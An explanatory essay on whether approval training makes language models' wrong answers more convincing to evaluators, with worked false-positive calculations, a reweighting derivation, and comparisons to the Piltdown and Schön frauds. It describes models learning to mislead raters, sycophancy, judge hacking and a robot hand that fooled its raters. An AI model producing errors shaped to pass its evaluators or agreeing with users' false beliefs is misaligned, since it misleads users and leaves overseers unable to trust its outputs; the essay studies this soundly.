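# Do approval-trained models produce errors shaped to match their evaluators' expectations?

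## What it would mean for errors to match evaluators' expectations

Developers train most AI chatbots and coding assistants in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text, mostly from the web. Then people, or other models standing in for people, judge its answers, and further training makes it produce more answers like the ones they accepted or preferred. This second stage is approval training. It rewards any answer the evaluator approves of, including a wrong answer that the evaluator mistakes for a right one. Researchers have therefore asked whether approval training shifts a model's errors toward those its evaluators are most likely to accept. Models clearly make errors, and some of those errors are convincing, but it is much harder to establish that approval training made them more convincing.

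A school arithmetic problem shows how a rater can catch one error and miss another. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The question is how many they drew in all, and the answer is 41. If a model answers "3", any rater who has read the question will reject it, since Quincy alone drew more than that. But if the model works out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, writes 5 + 8 + 28, and gives the total as 31, a rater who doesn't redo the addition will accept it, because the working is fine and the total is about the right size. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) records this answer from a small language model partway through training. The larger model that was scoring its answers accepted it.

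The example alone cannot show what could make a model give answers like 31 more often than answers like 3, because the model might have answered 31 before training began.

### How approval training works

The main form of approval training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. A programmer can write the scoring rule for a board game by hand, but nobody can write one for "a helpful answer". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes RLHF as replacing the hand-written rule with a learned model of people's preferences.

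First, a starting model that can already answer questions produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. From many such comparisons, developers train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the choices people made. Whether an answer is true affects its score only through those choices. If people pick a well-written wrong answer over a clumsy right one often enough, the best-fitting scores rank the wrong answer higher.

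In the last step, the model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and derive an exact formula for how the mix of answers changes. The weight on the penalty sets the optimisation strength. If the penalty is light, training may move the model far from its starting point to increase reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a family of variants that adjust the model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. Some developers replace the human raters with an AI judge, a language model that scores answers.

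*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes two substitutions between the developer's aim and the reward. First, the developer wants correct answers but collects verdicts from people with limited time. Second, because those people are too slow and expensive to score every answer in training, a reward model predicts their verdicts. It inherits their weaknesses and can have faults of its own. The paper cites a summarising model that learned to get high marks from an automatic scoring formula with summaries that people could barely read. Its errors scored well under the formula but would not have convinced any human, so whether an error is convincing depends on the evaluator.

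### The false-positive rate

A false positive occurs when an evaluator accepts a wrong answer, and a false negative occurs when it rejects a right one. False positives harm training more directly because they reward invalid solutions. In the experiments with AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), false positives made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 settings.

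The quantity at issue is the false-positive rate: of all the wrong answers a model gives, the share that the evaluator accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how it fits into total approval:

approval = accuracy × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (false-positive rate)

So approval can rise for quite different reasons. The table shows invented figures for a model that answers 1,000 questions before training and after each of three hypothetical training runs. The evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers in every case.

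| | Right answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 500 | 450 | 200 | 650 | 40% |
| More accurate, errors no more convincing | 700 | 630 | 120 | 750 | 40% |
| No more accurate, errors more convincing | 500 | 450 | 300 | 750 | 60% |
| Noticed errors corrected, others untouched | 700 | 630 | 200 | 830 | 67% |

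Neither total approval nor accuracy is enough on its own to tell whether a model's errors have become more convincing. Total approval is 750 both for the model that learned to answer better and for the model that learned only to make more convincing errors. Accuracy is 500 both for the starting model and for the model with more convincing errors.

In the bottom row, training corrected 200 answers that the evaluator used to reject and left every other wrong answer unchanged. The false-positive rate still rises from 40% to 67%, because the easily noticed errors are no longer among the wrong answers. A rise in the overall rate is therefore weak evidence that any error became more convincing.

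The remedy is to compare the same model before and after training, using only the questions it gets wrong both times. The bottom row has 300 such questions, and the evaluator accepts the same 200 answers before and after training, so the apparent rise disappears. If the other kind of training left the same 500 questions wrong, the rise from 40% to 60% remains. Wen and colleagues computed their false-positive rate this way. Their human evaluators did not know which version of the model had written an answer and never judged the same question twice.

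One of Wen and colleagues' programming exercises shows such a pair. The program had to decide whether a cinema clerk with an empty till could sell 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people holding 25-, 50- and 100-rouble notes and always give change. The starting model's program had a line that looked back at the notes of the two previous customers, and human evaluators easily saw that this would not work for the person at the front of the queue. After approval training, the model's program was still wrong, but it had no such line. The evaluator wrote five test cases and accepted the program when it passed them all. Across many pairs, Wen and colleagues found that the false-positive rate rose. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination in ICLR Blogposts, attributes much of the effect to faults in the training set-up.

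The comparison should stay within one model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty evaluators, cites an AI judge that correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Comparing an old model with a newer, more capable one would therefore show errors becoming more convincing whether or not approval training contributed.

Refusals complicate the count further. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) sorted the answers of 32 models into correct, incorrect and avoidant (refusals and replies that don't answer the question). Models adjusted to follow instructions gave more correct answers than raw models and avoided far fewer questions, but plausible wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. Users see these as new, convincing errors, but a test limited to questions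 answered wrongly both before and after the adjustment leaves them out, because the earlier model gave no wrong answer to compare. The adjustments included several methods besides human feedback, so the results can't be attributed to approval training alone.

### Three explanations of a convincing error

Imitation is the simplest explanation for errors that match evaluators' expectations. A language model learns from human writing, which contains confidently stated mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions built to draw out such mistakes, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the text the model learned from. One example is the claim that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. A reader who has heard the same thing will accept it. On this account, the errors already sounded right before approval training, which need not have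 contributed anything.

Under filtering, training corrects the errors that users complain about or raters mark down, and leaves the ones nobody noticed. John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that RLHF will probably fix some problems while leaving the rest far less visible. In the pure form of filtering (the bottom row of the table), the model would have made each surviving error anyway, and training has only removed the others.

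The remaining explanation is that training itself changed the model's wrong answers. The model is no better at arithmetic, but on a sum it cannot do, it used to answer 3 and now answers 31, because training rewarded answers like 31 and not answers like 3.

If imitation alone explains why errors match evaluators' expectations, the false-positive rate should be as high before approval training as after it. If filtering explains the match, the overall rate should rise, but it should stay the same on questions the model gets wrong both before and after training. If training shaped the errors themselves, the rate should rise on those questions too, even with the same evaluator, and should tend to keep rising as training continues.

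Almost any further training might make a model's prose smoother, so it helps to have a control, a second copy of the starting model trained in the same way but rewarded for actual correctness instead of approval. Wen and colleagues ran this control with human evaluators, and Zhou ran it with an AI judge. In both cases, rewarding correctness produced much less of the effect, or none, which suggests that the approval reward causes it.

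Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether training increases the share of errors that the evaluator misses. Zhang trained three small coding models using a handful of weak tests per task as the evaluator, then used a far larger set of tests to find wrong programs that had passed the weak ones. The share of such programs stayed flat during training in two models and fell in the third. Zhang also sampled programs from the untrained models and kept only those that passed the weak tests. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the characteristic wrong output appeared in these programs at least as often as it did in training. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the models already made and did not introduce new ones. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and Zhang limits the claims to that scale.

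Of Zhang's two findings, the flat trend is the stronger evidence against movement. Training can still be responsible for an error that already occurs in the starting model, because approval training mostly works by making some existing answers more likely and others less likely. Shapira and colleagues argue more generally that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward rather than creating it. Zhou obtained the same pattern of inflated approval without training, by drawing several answers from an unchanged model and keeping one that the judge liked. If training raises the frequency of a convincing wrong answer from one reply in fifty to one in five, it has moved the model, even though the model could already produce that answer.

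### What the evaluator gets wrong

Training can move a model towards errors the evaluator accepts only if the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern. A tired rater who passes one wrong answer in ten at random gives no particular wrong answer an advantage. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random evaluator errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can learn to trigger lead to stalled progress or collapse. Blind spots, the kinds of output an evaluator systematically misjudges, arise in different ways.

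An evaluator may expect something false. A rater who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will mark that claim as right and, just as damaging, mark the true answer as wrong. Giving this rater more time does not help much, because the rater sees no reason to check.

Other evaluators have no false belief about the answer but cannot check it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses raters who see only part of what a system did, and gives the example of an AI that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing when they are not. The owner had no fixed idea of what the balance should be, but access to the bank statement would expose the error. Evaluators in this position rely on signs of quality. Wen and colleagues list several, including assertiveness and length, that earlier studies had found to win approval for flawed answers. To win approval from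 these evaluators, an error needs to look like good work but does not need to match any belief about the answer.

An evaluator may also state a belief, as when a user writes "I make it 31, is that right?" Sycophancy is agreeing with what a user believes or wants to hear when it is false or unsound. Shapira and colleagues distinguish it from failures of competence, which occur even when the user has given no opinion. This distinction suggests a simple check, which is asking the question again without the user's view and seeing whether the error goes away. Sycophancy is also the most literal case of an error that fits an expectation, because the expectation is in the prompt and the model can match it user by user.

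Errors can match evaluators' expectations without the model intending to deceive anyone. Wentworth recalls a simulated robot hand that people trained by rating its attempts to grasp a ball. It learned to hold itself in front of the ball, which made it look to the person watching as if it had a grip. Raters approved of that position and training made it more frequent, which explains the behaviour without assuming that the hand had a plan. Some researchers call such cases "deception", but they define the word by effects. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) uses it to mean systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than truth. Scott Emmons, interviewed in AXRP's episode *33* (2024), gives a stricter definition with two conditions: the evaluator rates the system's behaviour as better than it is, and rates it higher than they would have rated the behaviour of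 the best available system. Both conditions concern what the evaluator believes, so a researcher can test them without knowing what goes on inside the model.

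## Piltdown Man and Jan Hendrik Schön: frauds that fitted what experts expected

Scientific fraud is a useful comparison for approval training because a forger also has to make something false that a particular evaluator will accept. In 1912, bones from a gravel pit at Piltdown, in southern England, seemed to supply the missing link between apes and humans. Scientists did not prove until 1953 that the jaw came from a modern ape. Between 2000 and 2002, Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, published a series of spectacular results about electronic devices made from carbon-based materials. He had altered or invented much of the data.

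Both frauds gave experts much of what they expected to see. The Piltdown forger started from an expectation that was common knowledge in the field. Schön kept changing his fabrications in response to reactions from referees and colleagues, so his case is more like training.

### The missing link that British scientists expected

Charles Dawson, a Sussex solicitor and amateur fossil collector, announced the find in December 1912 with Arthur Smith Woodward, who ran the geology department at what is now the Natural History Museum in London. They showed the Geological Society pieces of a thick, human-like skull and part of an ape-like lower jaw with two worn molars, along with stone tools and fossil animal bones. Smith Woodward named the creature *Eoanthropus dawsoni*, "Dawson's dawn man".

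Scientists had very few early human fossils to compare with Piltdown Man, but they had a firm idea of what an early human should look like. According to *The Elimination of Piltdown Man* (Hazell, 1959), a human braincase with an ape-like jaw matched both Darwin's prediction and what anthropologists felt sure they would find. The theory was that the brain evolved first and the rest of the body followed. The anatomist Grafton Elliot Smith, who studied the Piltdown braincase, wrote that "the gradual perfecting of the brain", not upright posture or speech, had made man from ape. Stephen Jay Gould quotes the remark in an essay reprinted by Janata Weekly as *Posture Maketh the Man*, and adds that very few scientists thought posture came first.

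The location also fitted what experts expected. As the palaeontologist Darren Naish explains in Scientific American's *Piltdown Man and the Dualist Contention*, scientists at the time thought human evolution had happened in Europe and Asia. An early human jaw had been found near Heidelberg, Germany, in 1907, and Dawson promised a skull that would rival the jaw in solidity in his first letter to Smith Woodward about the Piltdown find.

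Most of these descriptions date from after the exposure, when it was easy to see which expectations the bones had matched. Elliot Smith's remark is better evidence, because he wrote it decades before anyone proved the jaw was a fake.

### How the forger altered the bones

An anatomist would have recognised a complete orangutan jaw, so the forger had to disguise this one. *New genetic and morphological evidence suggests a single hoaxer created ‘Piltdown man’* (De Groote, Girdland Flink and colleagues, 2016) uses scans of the bones to work out how this was done. The forger probably pulled the jaw apart from its two ends, which cracked it lengthwise and widened the tooth sockets. Ape molars have long curved roots that break easily, and the forger dug into the bone beneath them, perhaps to retrieve broken root tips that an X-ray would have shown. The forger then filed the molars flat to imitate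 human wear, polished them and fixed them back in with a putty like a white dental filling.

Other alterations made the bones look old. The forger chose unusually thick pieces of human skull, packed gravel into cavities in the bones and teeth, plugged the holes with pebbles, and stained everything reddish-brown to match the gravel pit. De Groote points out in Scientific American's *Solving the Piltdown Man Scientific Fraud* that the gravel would also have made the bones heavier, so they felt more like fossils.

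The Piltdown jaw had lost the joint that fits against the skull, so nobody could test whether the two belonged together. In 1915 Gerrit Smith Miller, a mammal specialist in Washington, attributed the damage to chance, at least in print, but remarked that "deliberate malice would hardly have been more successful" in breaking the fossils so conveniently.

The flat molars countered the obvious objection that the jaw was an ape's, because apes' molars do not normally wear flat. But the forger's work was poor in places that few people checked. The biting surfaces of the two molars did not line up, and the teeth had file marks. Hawks argues in *Scientists doubted the Piltdown hoax from the beginning* that these marks should have made the hoax obvious even in 1912. Very few scientists saw the originals. The others worked from plaster casts, which reproduce the shape of a bone but cannot show what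 it is made of.

### Early objections and the exposure of 1953

Some anatomists objected almost at once. David Waterston of King's College London argued in 1913 that putting this jaw with this skull was like joining a chimpanzee's foot to a human leg. Miller concluded in 1915 that the skull was human and that the jaw belonged to a previously unknown European chimpanzee. Lyne, a dental surgeon, pointed out that a canine tooth found at the site in 1913 was heavily worn, although its open root showed it was from a young animal. Hazell records that a well-known dental anatomist scornfully rejected this point and that other experts sided with the anatomist.

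The sceptics disagreed with each other. Aleš Hrdlička, a curator at the National Museum of Natural History in Washington, examined the originals and doubted that the jaw and skull belonged together. But Hawks notes that Hrdlička thought the jaw was quite unlike a chimpanzee's, the opposite of Miller's view. Those who published objections generally treated the bones as genuine fossils that had ended up in the same gravel by accident.

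In 1915 Dawson reported a second set of remains, another tooth and more skull fragments, from a site about three kilometres away. Some doubters changed their minds, because two accidental mixtures of ape and human remains seemed much less likely than one. Hrdlička noticed that the new molar matched those in the original jaw in size, shape and wear. "A duplication of all this in two distinct individuals would be almost impossible," he wrote in 1922. He correctly concluded that the tooth came from the same animal as the jaw, and suggested that somebody had made a mistake about where it was found.

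Accounts differ on how widely scientists believed in Piltdown Man. Hazell describes almost universal agreement at first. Weiner, Oakley and Le Gros Clark, who exposed the hoax in *The Solution of the Piltdown Problem* (1953), say that most anthropologists had remained sceptical or puzzled. The accounts probably differ partly because they describe different periods. During the 1920s and 1930s, researchers in China, Indonesia and Africa found early human fossils with the reverse combination, an ape-like skull with human-like jaws and teeth, and Piltdown Man came to look like an oddity.

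The first chemical test of the Piltdown bones helped the forgery. Buried bone absorbs fluorine over time, so Kenneth Oakley of the British Museum measured the bones' fluorine in 1949. On small samples, his method could not distinguish a modern bone from a fairly old one. But it showed that the jaw was no older than the skull, which seemed to support the view that both came from one individual.

Joseph Weiner, an Oxford anthropologist, then suggested that someone had faked the jaw. To test the idea, he filed and stained a chimpanzee's teeth, and they looked remarkably like the Piltdown ones. More accurate measurements in 1953 showed that the skull contained about 0.1% fluorine and the jaw less than 0.03%. Bone also loses nitrogen as it ages. The jaw still had 3.9%, close to the 4.1% in fresh bone, while the original skull pieces averaged 1.4%. Weiner and colleagues found iron staining all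 the way through the skull fragments but mostly on the surface of the jaw. The jaw also contained chromate, a chemical that Dawson had put on the first skull fragments, supposedly to harden them. Smith Woodward was present when the jaw was dug up, so someone must have stained it before then.

### Whether criticism shaped the later Piltdown finds

De Groote and colleagues investigated how many people were involved. They recovered short stretches of DNA from the canine and from the molar at the second site. The two sequences were identical and matched orangutans from Borneo. They got no DNA from the jaw, but the shape of its teeth and sockets linked it to both teeth. The human skull pieces came from at least two people. The same gravel, pebbles and putty turned up at both sites, which suggests that one person did all the work. Dawson is the most likely suspect, because nobody found anything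 at Piltdown when he was absent and he never told anyone exactly where the second site was. De Groote and colleagues still call it uncertain whether he acted alone. *Notorious ‘ape-man’ fossil hoax pinned on one wrongdoer*, in Science News, goes further and describes the study as ruling out co-conspirators.

The forger may have produced the canine in response to criticism. The first finds did not include one, so Smith Woodward put a model canine in his reconstruction of the jaw, which in effect showed the forger what the missing tooth should look like. On 11 August 1913 Arthur Keith of the Royal College of Surgeons ridiculed the reconstruction at a medical congress in London. On 30 August a canine very similar to the model turned up in the gravel, and many of the critics fell silent. The artificial wear on the molar from the second site was also much more skilful than the wear on the first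 two molars, possibly because the forger had followed the debate about them.

This evidence is suggestive at best. De Groote and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the forger followed a plan from the start or reacted to events, and that both may be true. The bones shown in December 1912 matched what experts already expected. If criticism influenced the fraud after that, it did so only a few times in three years.

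### Schön's results at Bell Labs

Schön came to Bell Labs from the University of Konstanz in Germany in the late 1990s. He worked on crystals and plastics made of carbon-based molecules, through which electric charge usually moves slowly. He became famous for reporting, with his coauthors, that these materials could work as lasers, as transistors the size of a single molecule, and as superconductors, which carry current with no resistance (Physics Today, *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*, 2002). If the results had been real, cheap plastics might one day have replaced silicon chips. Schön published 45 papers in 2001 alone, according to the physicist Myriam Sarachik's 2009 review of *Plastic Fantastic*, the journalist Eugenie Samuel Reich's book about the case.

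According to Garisto's *September 2002* (2022), which draws on Reich's book, Schön started with small adjustments while still at Konstanz, smoothing his data to agree with accepted values. At Bell Labs he measured the current through crystals of alpha-sexithiophene and got disappointing results. He altered the curve to show a much higher current and then found it far easier to interest journal editors.

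Later Schön often took no measurements. Physicists usually have a formula for how a quantity such as electrical resistance should change with temperature. Anyone can put a series of temperatures into the formula, plot the results, and call them data. Another review of Reich's book, CERN Courier's *Plastic Fantastic* (2010), remarks that Schön seemed to write his papers backwards, starting with the conclusions and then producing data to support them, often from equations. Many of these supposed measurements matched predictions, which helped him.

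One of his papers claimed superconductivity in crystals of carbon-60, a molecule shaped like a football. A graph of a sample's resistance against temperature showed a sudden drop where the sample supposedly became a superconductor. Schön later admitted that the curve at temperatures above the drop came from a formula, but he insisted that he had measured the drop itself. "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better," he told the investigators.

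### How Schön used his critics

Before accepting a paper, a scientific journal's editor usually sends it to other specialists, called referees, who point out weaknesses and ask for further evidence. The historian of physics David Kaiser argues in American Scientist (2009) that careful refereeing helped Schön, because he learned from it what would convince a sceptic. Referees asked whether he had looked for a particular effect that a real superconductor should show, or whether he had measured some further quantity. He then sent back the requested results, which were just what the referees expected. Reich makes the same point in an article quoted in Science 2.0's *Jan Hendrik Schön World Class Physics Fraud Gets Last Laugh*, writing that the fraud turned journal review into "opportunities for additional fabrication".

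Sarachik writes that colleagues' enthusiasm also helped to guide Schön, and that he knew which claims would cause the most excitement. When he could not answer a question, he quickly announced another, even more dramatic finding.

The evidence for this account is good but hard to check. In *The Schoen Affair*, a summary of a talk on her research, Reich lists interviews with 125 scientists, emails and the referees' reports as her sources. Kaiser adds that she obtained correspondence between editors and referees about 17 of Schön's submissions. But he complains that the notes in her book cite mostly published material, so it is hard to trace a claim to the letter or interview behind it. His review also doesn't give the number of fabrications that were made in response to a specific request.

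Some of the evaluation was also lax. *Science* published Schön's papers more than 25% faster than its average, and at least once accepted one based on a single referee's report, against its own written policy. The science writer Philip Ball describes referees who began with a glowing recommendation and mentioned serious problems only in passing, so editors did not realise how much the problems mattered. Schön therefore learned both what his critics wanted and that he could often get published without fully satisfying them.

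### Doubts, duplicated noise and the committee's findings

Some physicists were suspicious well before the exposure. Robert Laughlin, a Nobel laureate, said repeatedly that the results had to be fraudulent, but according to CERN Courier, people discounted his opinion because they thought him too sceptical in general. Paul Solomon, an IBM researcher, wrote to *Nature* with colleagues in December 2001 to question the reasoning in one of the papers. Times Higher Education's *For whom the Bell tolls?* quotes him as saying that it seemed to go against basic things he had assumed to be correct.

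Many other groups tried to reproduce the results and failed. Doug Natelson of Rice University told Garisto that his group's devices did not behave like Schön's. These failures should have counted heavily against Schön, but Ball notes that highly skilled researchers assumed their own incompetence was to blame. The key equipment was in Konstanz, and Schön admitted that it did not always work for him either, so a failed attempt could always be explained without doubting his results.

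The noise in Schön's graphs exposed him. Every real measurement includes small random fluctuations, so two experiments on different devices never produce exactly the same jagged line. In the spring of 2002, physicists inside and outside Bell Labs noticed that graphs in several of his papers, supposedly showing different devices, were identical down to the smallest bumps. He called it a clerical error and offered replacement figures, according to Salon (2002). A referee who read one paper at a time could not have seen the problem, because finding it required comparing two graphs. Hrdlička had similarly become suspicious of the second Piltdown molar by comparing it with the first jaw.

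In May 2002 Bell Labs asked five scientists, led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, to investigate. They started with complaints about 25 papers, which had 20 coauthors between them, and examined 24 specific allegations. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) concluded that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24. Another six were troubling but lacked compelling evidence, and two had no clear connection to a publication. The committee cleared all the coauthors of misconduct, none of whom had witnessed any of the most important results.

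The allegations fell into three groups: data reused to represent something else, data too precise to be real, and results that contradicted known physics. The worst case of reuse was a graph of the resistance of a plastic, polythiophene, at four densities of electric charge, with superconductivity at the highest. The committee obtained the plotting data from an early draft and found that dividing one of the four curves by 3.96 made it match another at all but one point. In a widely circulated manuscript about insulating films, the data were so regular that Schön would have needed some 5,000 measurements to obtain them.

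The committee could not check Schön's claims directly because no working devices survived and he had deleted almost all of his original data files. He said his old computer had lacked space for them. Bell Labs fired him as soon as the report came out. He still maintained that he had observed the effects he described.

### A study of AI in a materials laboratory

MIT disowned a much-discussed economics paper in 2025 without saying publicly whether anyone had committed fraud. The paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, was posted by a doctoral student in November 2024 and reported on a large company's introduction of an AI tool in a laboratory with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials,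 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovations. It seemed to offer what economists want from such a study: a real company, a large workforce, and random assignment of the tool, which makes for a fair comparison. It also added to an existing debate, because earlier studies had found that AI helped less skilled workers most, whereas this one reported that the best scientists gained most. Two of MIT's leading economists praised it, and Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it. In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew about materials research asked the two economists how the technology was supposed to work, a question outside their field. In May, MIT declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of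 the data" or "in the veracity of the research contained in the paper". It asked for the paper's withdrawal and said that the author was no longer at MIT. Citing privacy law and its own policy, it did not disclose the outcome of its internal review.

### How far the comparison with training goes

Historians have long treated forgeries as evidence of what people took for granted, because a forger has to decide what will pass as genuine. This idea comes from research on the Renaissance, including *Forgers and Critics* (1990) by the historian Anthony Grafton, who also describes an arms race in which better detection led to better fakes. Kaiser's American Scientist review applies the idea to Schön. On this view, the Piltdown bones show what anatomists looked at in 1912, such as tooth wear, colour and skull thickness. The errors that a model's evaluators accept might similarly show what the evaluators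 do and do not check.

Famous frauds are weak evidence that forgers adapt to expectations, because the frauds we remember are mostly ones that people believed for a time. Those would tend to match expectations even if forgers had no idea what experts wanted. Suppose that 200 forgers each make one fake without trying to match expectations, and half of the fakes happen to match. If experts accept 60 of the 100 that match and 5 of the 100 that don't, then 60 of the 65 successful frauds, or 92%, fit expectations. Filtering can make a model's remaining errors look more convincing in the same way.

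Dawson's career may illustrate this. De Groote's article for general readers attributes at least 38 forgeries to him, including Roman tiles and a statuette. In 1909 he complained to Smith Woodward that he was still waiting for the big find. Piltdown may have succeeded partly because experts chose it from among his dozens of fakes. Other frauds may have fitted expectations so well that nobody has discovered them. Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, told Physics Today that accusations of fabricated data were very rare, "although we don't know what's not being caught".

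Changes within a single fraud are less open to this objection, for the same reason that comparing one model before and after training is better than comparing two different models. The Piltdown canine appeared after Keith's attack, and Schön supplied extra results after referees asked for them. In both cases, the false evidence answered an earlier criticism. The canine is a single event whose timing could be a coincidence, so Schön's dealings with referees are the stronger evidence that approval can shape what a person fabricates.

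A forger intends to deceive, but a model in training need not intend anything. Schön denied any such intention, writing that he "never wanted to mislead anybody", but the committee found that he had acted intentionally or recklessly. Intention matters in practice because it allows planning. The Piltdown forger could put gravel inside a tooth before anyone thought of looking there, whereas training can reward a convincing error only after the model has produced it. However, people can also make errors that match expectations without anyone deceiving them. *Betrayers of the Truth* gives the example of N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that French physicists believed they had detected.

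Several of Schön's claims also went against what experts expected. He reported superconductivity where other researchers had looked for it and not found it. Sarachik points out that some of his devices needed voltages that would have destroyed them. The drop in resistance in his carbon-60 graph was much sharper than physicists would expect in so thin a layer. In the manuscript about insulating films, the measurements followed a bell curve, but theory predicted a different shape.

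Schön's headline claims were mostly things that physicists hoped for. Physics World wrote that he seemed able to grab "every holy grail in the business". He matched expectations mainly in the supporting evidence, by supplying the measurements that ought to exist if the claim were true. In the same way, a rater may accept a surprising answer from a model because each line of the working looks right. Schön's data sometimes matched expectations too well. According to Kaiser, the first serious inquiry began when a specialist noticed that some of the data followed a predicted curve perfectly, without the scatter of real measurements.

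Referees told Schön in writing which measurement was missing, so he knew what to fabricate. A model in training usually gets only a score, which doesn't show what was missing, but the model can try far more answers than Schön could have sent to a journal.

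## How rewarding approval changes the mix of wrong answers

A score carries much less information than a referee's letter, but it is enough to shift a model's wrong answers towards those the evaluator accepts. A short calculation shows why, using an idealised form of approval training in which the model ends up with the mix of answers that has the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

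### The reweighting formula

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. Dividing it by the optimisation strength makes the penalty lighter as strength goes up. The best mix of answers to a question then follows a formula:

new probability = starting probability × e^(strength × reward) ÷ Z

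Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. At a strength of 3, the probability of an answer with a reward of 1 rises by a factor of about 20 relative to that of an answer with a reward of 0. An answer that the starting model never gives still has a probability of zero, however high its reward.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any mix of answers, the average reward minus the penalty equals a constant minus a term proportional to the divergence between that mix and the one in the formula. Divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two mixes are the same, so the total is highest when they match. Physicists know the result as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

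### Why the false-positive rate rises on a single question

The formula uses the same Z for every wrong answer to a given question, so Z does not affect their relative proportions. The wrong answers therefore follow the same formula among themselves, whatever happens to the right ones.

When the strength increases slightly, wrong answers with more reward than the average wrong answer gain share, and those with less lose it. Each answer's share changes at a rate equal to that share times the difference found by subtracting the average reward from the answer's own. Multiplying each rate by the answer's reward and adding the results gives the rate at which the average reward of the wrong answers rises. This rate equals the variance of their rewards, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. This is a standard identity in statistics, and *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy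 Optimization* (2026) uses it to analyse how training behaves at high strength.

A variance cannot be negative, so the average reward of the wrong answers cannot fall. If the reward is the evaluator's chance of accepting an answer, that average is the false-positive rate. So on any single question, stronger approval training raises the false-positive rate unless the evaluator accepts all the wrong answers equally often.

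The result holds even if the evaluator approves of right answers far more than wrong ones, because the calculation depends only on differences among the wrong answers. But a good evaluator does limit the false-positive rate, which can never exceed the acceptance rate of the most convincing wrong answer. If the evaluator accepts no kind of error more than 3% of the time, the false-positive rate is at most 3%.

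### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives a plausible wrong answer 20% of the time and an implausible one 40% of the time. The evaluator accepts 90% of the right answers, 80% of the plausible wrong ones and 10% of the implausible ones, and the reward for each kind of answer equals its chance of acceptance. At a strength of 3, the formula multiplies the starting probabilities by e^2.7, e^2.4 and e^0.3, which are about 14.9, 11.0 and 1.35. The products are 5.95, 2.20 and 0.54, and dividing each by their total gives 68% right answers, 25% plausible wrong ones and 6% implausible ones.

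| | Right | Plausible wrong | Implausible wrong | False-positive rate | Accepted errors as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 20% | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| Approval rewarded, strength 3 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 66% | 21% |
| Approval rewarded, strength 10 | 84% | 16% | under 0.1% | 80% | 12% |
| Truth rewarded, strength 3 | 93% | 2% | 5% | 33% | 2% |

Approval training at strength 3 raises accuracy from 40% to 68%, but a wrong answer is now twice as likely to be accepted by the evaluator. Rejected errors fall from 40% of all answers to 11%, while accepted errors stay at about 20%, so someone who sees only the accepted answers meets about as many mistakes per hundred questions as before.

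Rewarding truth means giving every right answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. At the same strength, accuracy reaches 93%. Plausible and implausible wrong answers both become much rarer, but implausible ones are still twice as common, so the false-positive rate stays at 33%. This makes a control model rewarded for correctness informative, since in the ideal case its remaining errors are no more convincing than those it made before training.

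In this example the evaluator slightly prefers right answers to plausible wrong ones, so very strong training reduces the accepted errors too. If the 90% and the 80% are exchanged, the evaluator slightly prefers the plausible wrong answers. Accuracy then rises to a peak of about 56% as the implausible answers disappear, falls back to 42% at strength 10, and drops to 21% at strength 20. A developer who measured accuracy only early in training would miss the decline.

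Errors that start out rare can also become common. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model with one good output and a number of bad ones that an AI judge mistakenly prefers. Suppose the starting model produces a bad output 1% of the time and the judge scores the bad outputs one point higher than the good one. The judge will look accurate on a sample of the starting model's work, because it can go wrong on only 1 output in 100. But by the formula, bad outputs make up 17% of the total at strength 3 and 60% at strength 5.

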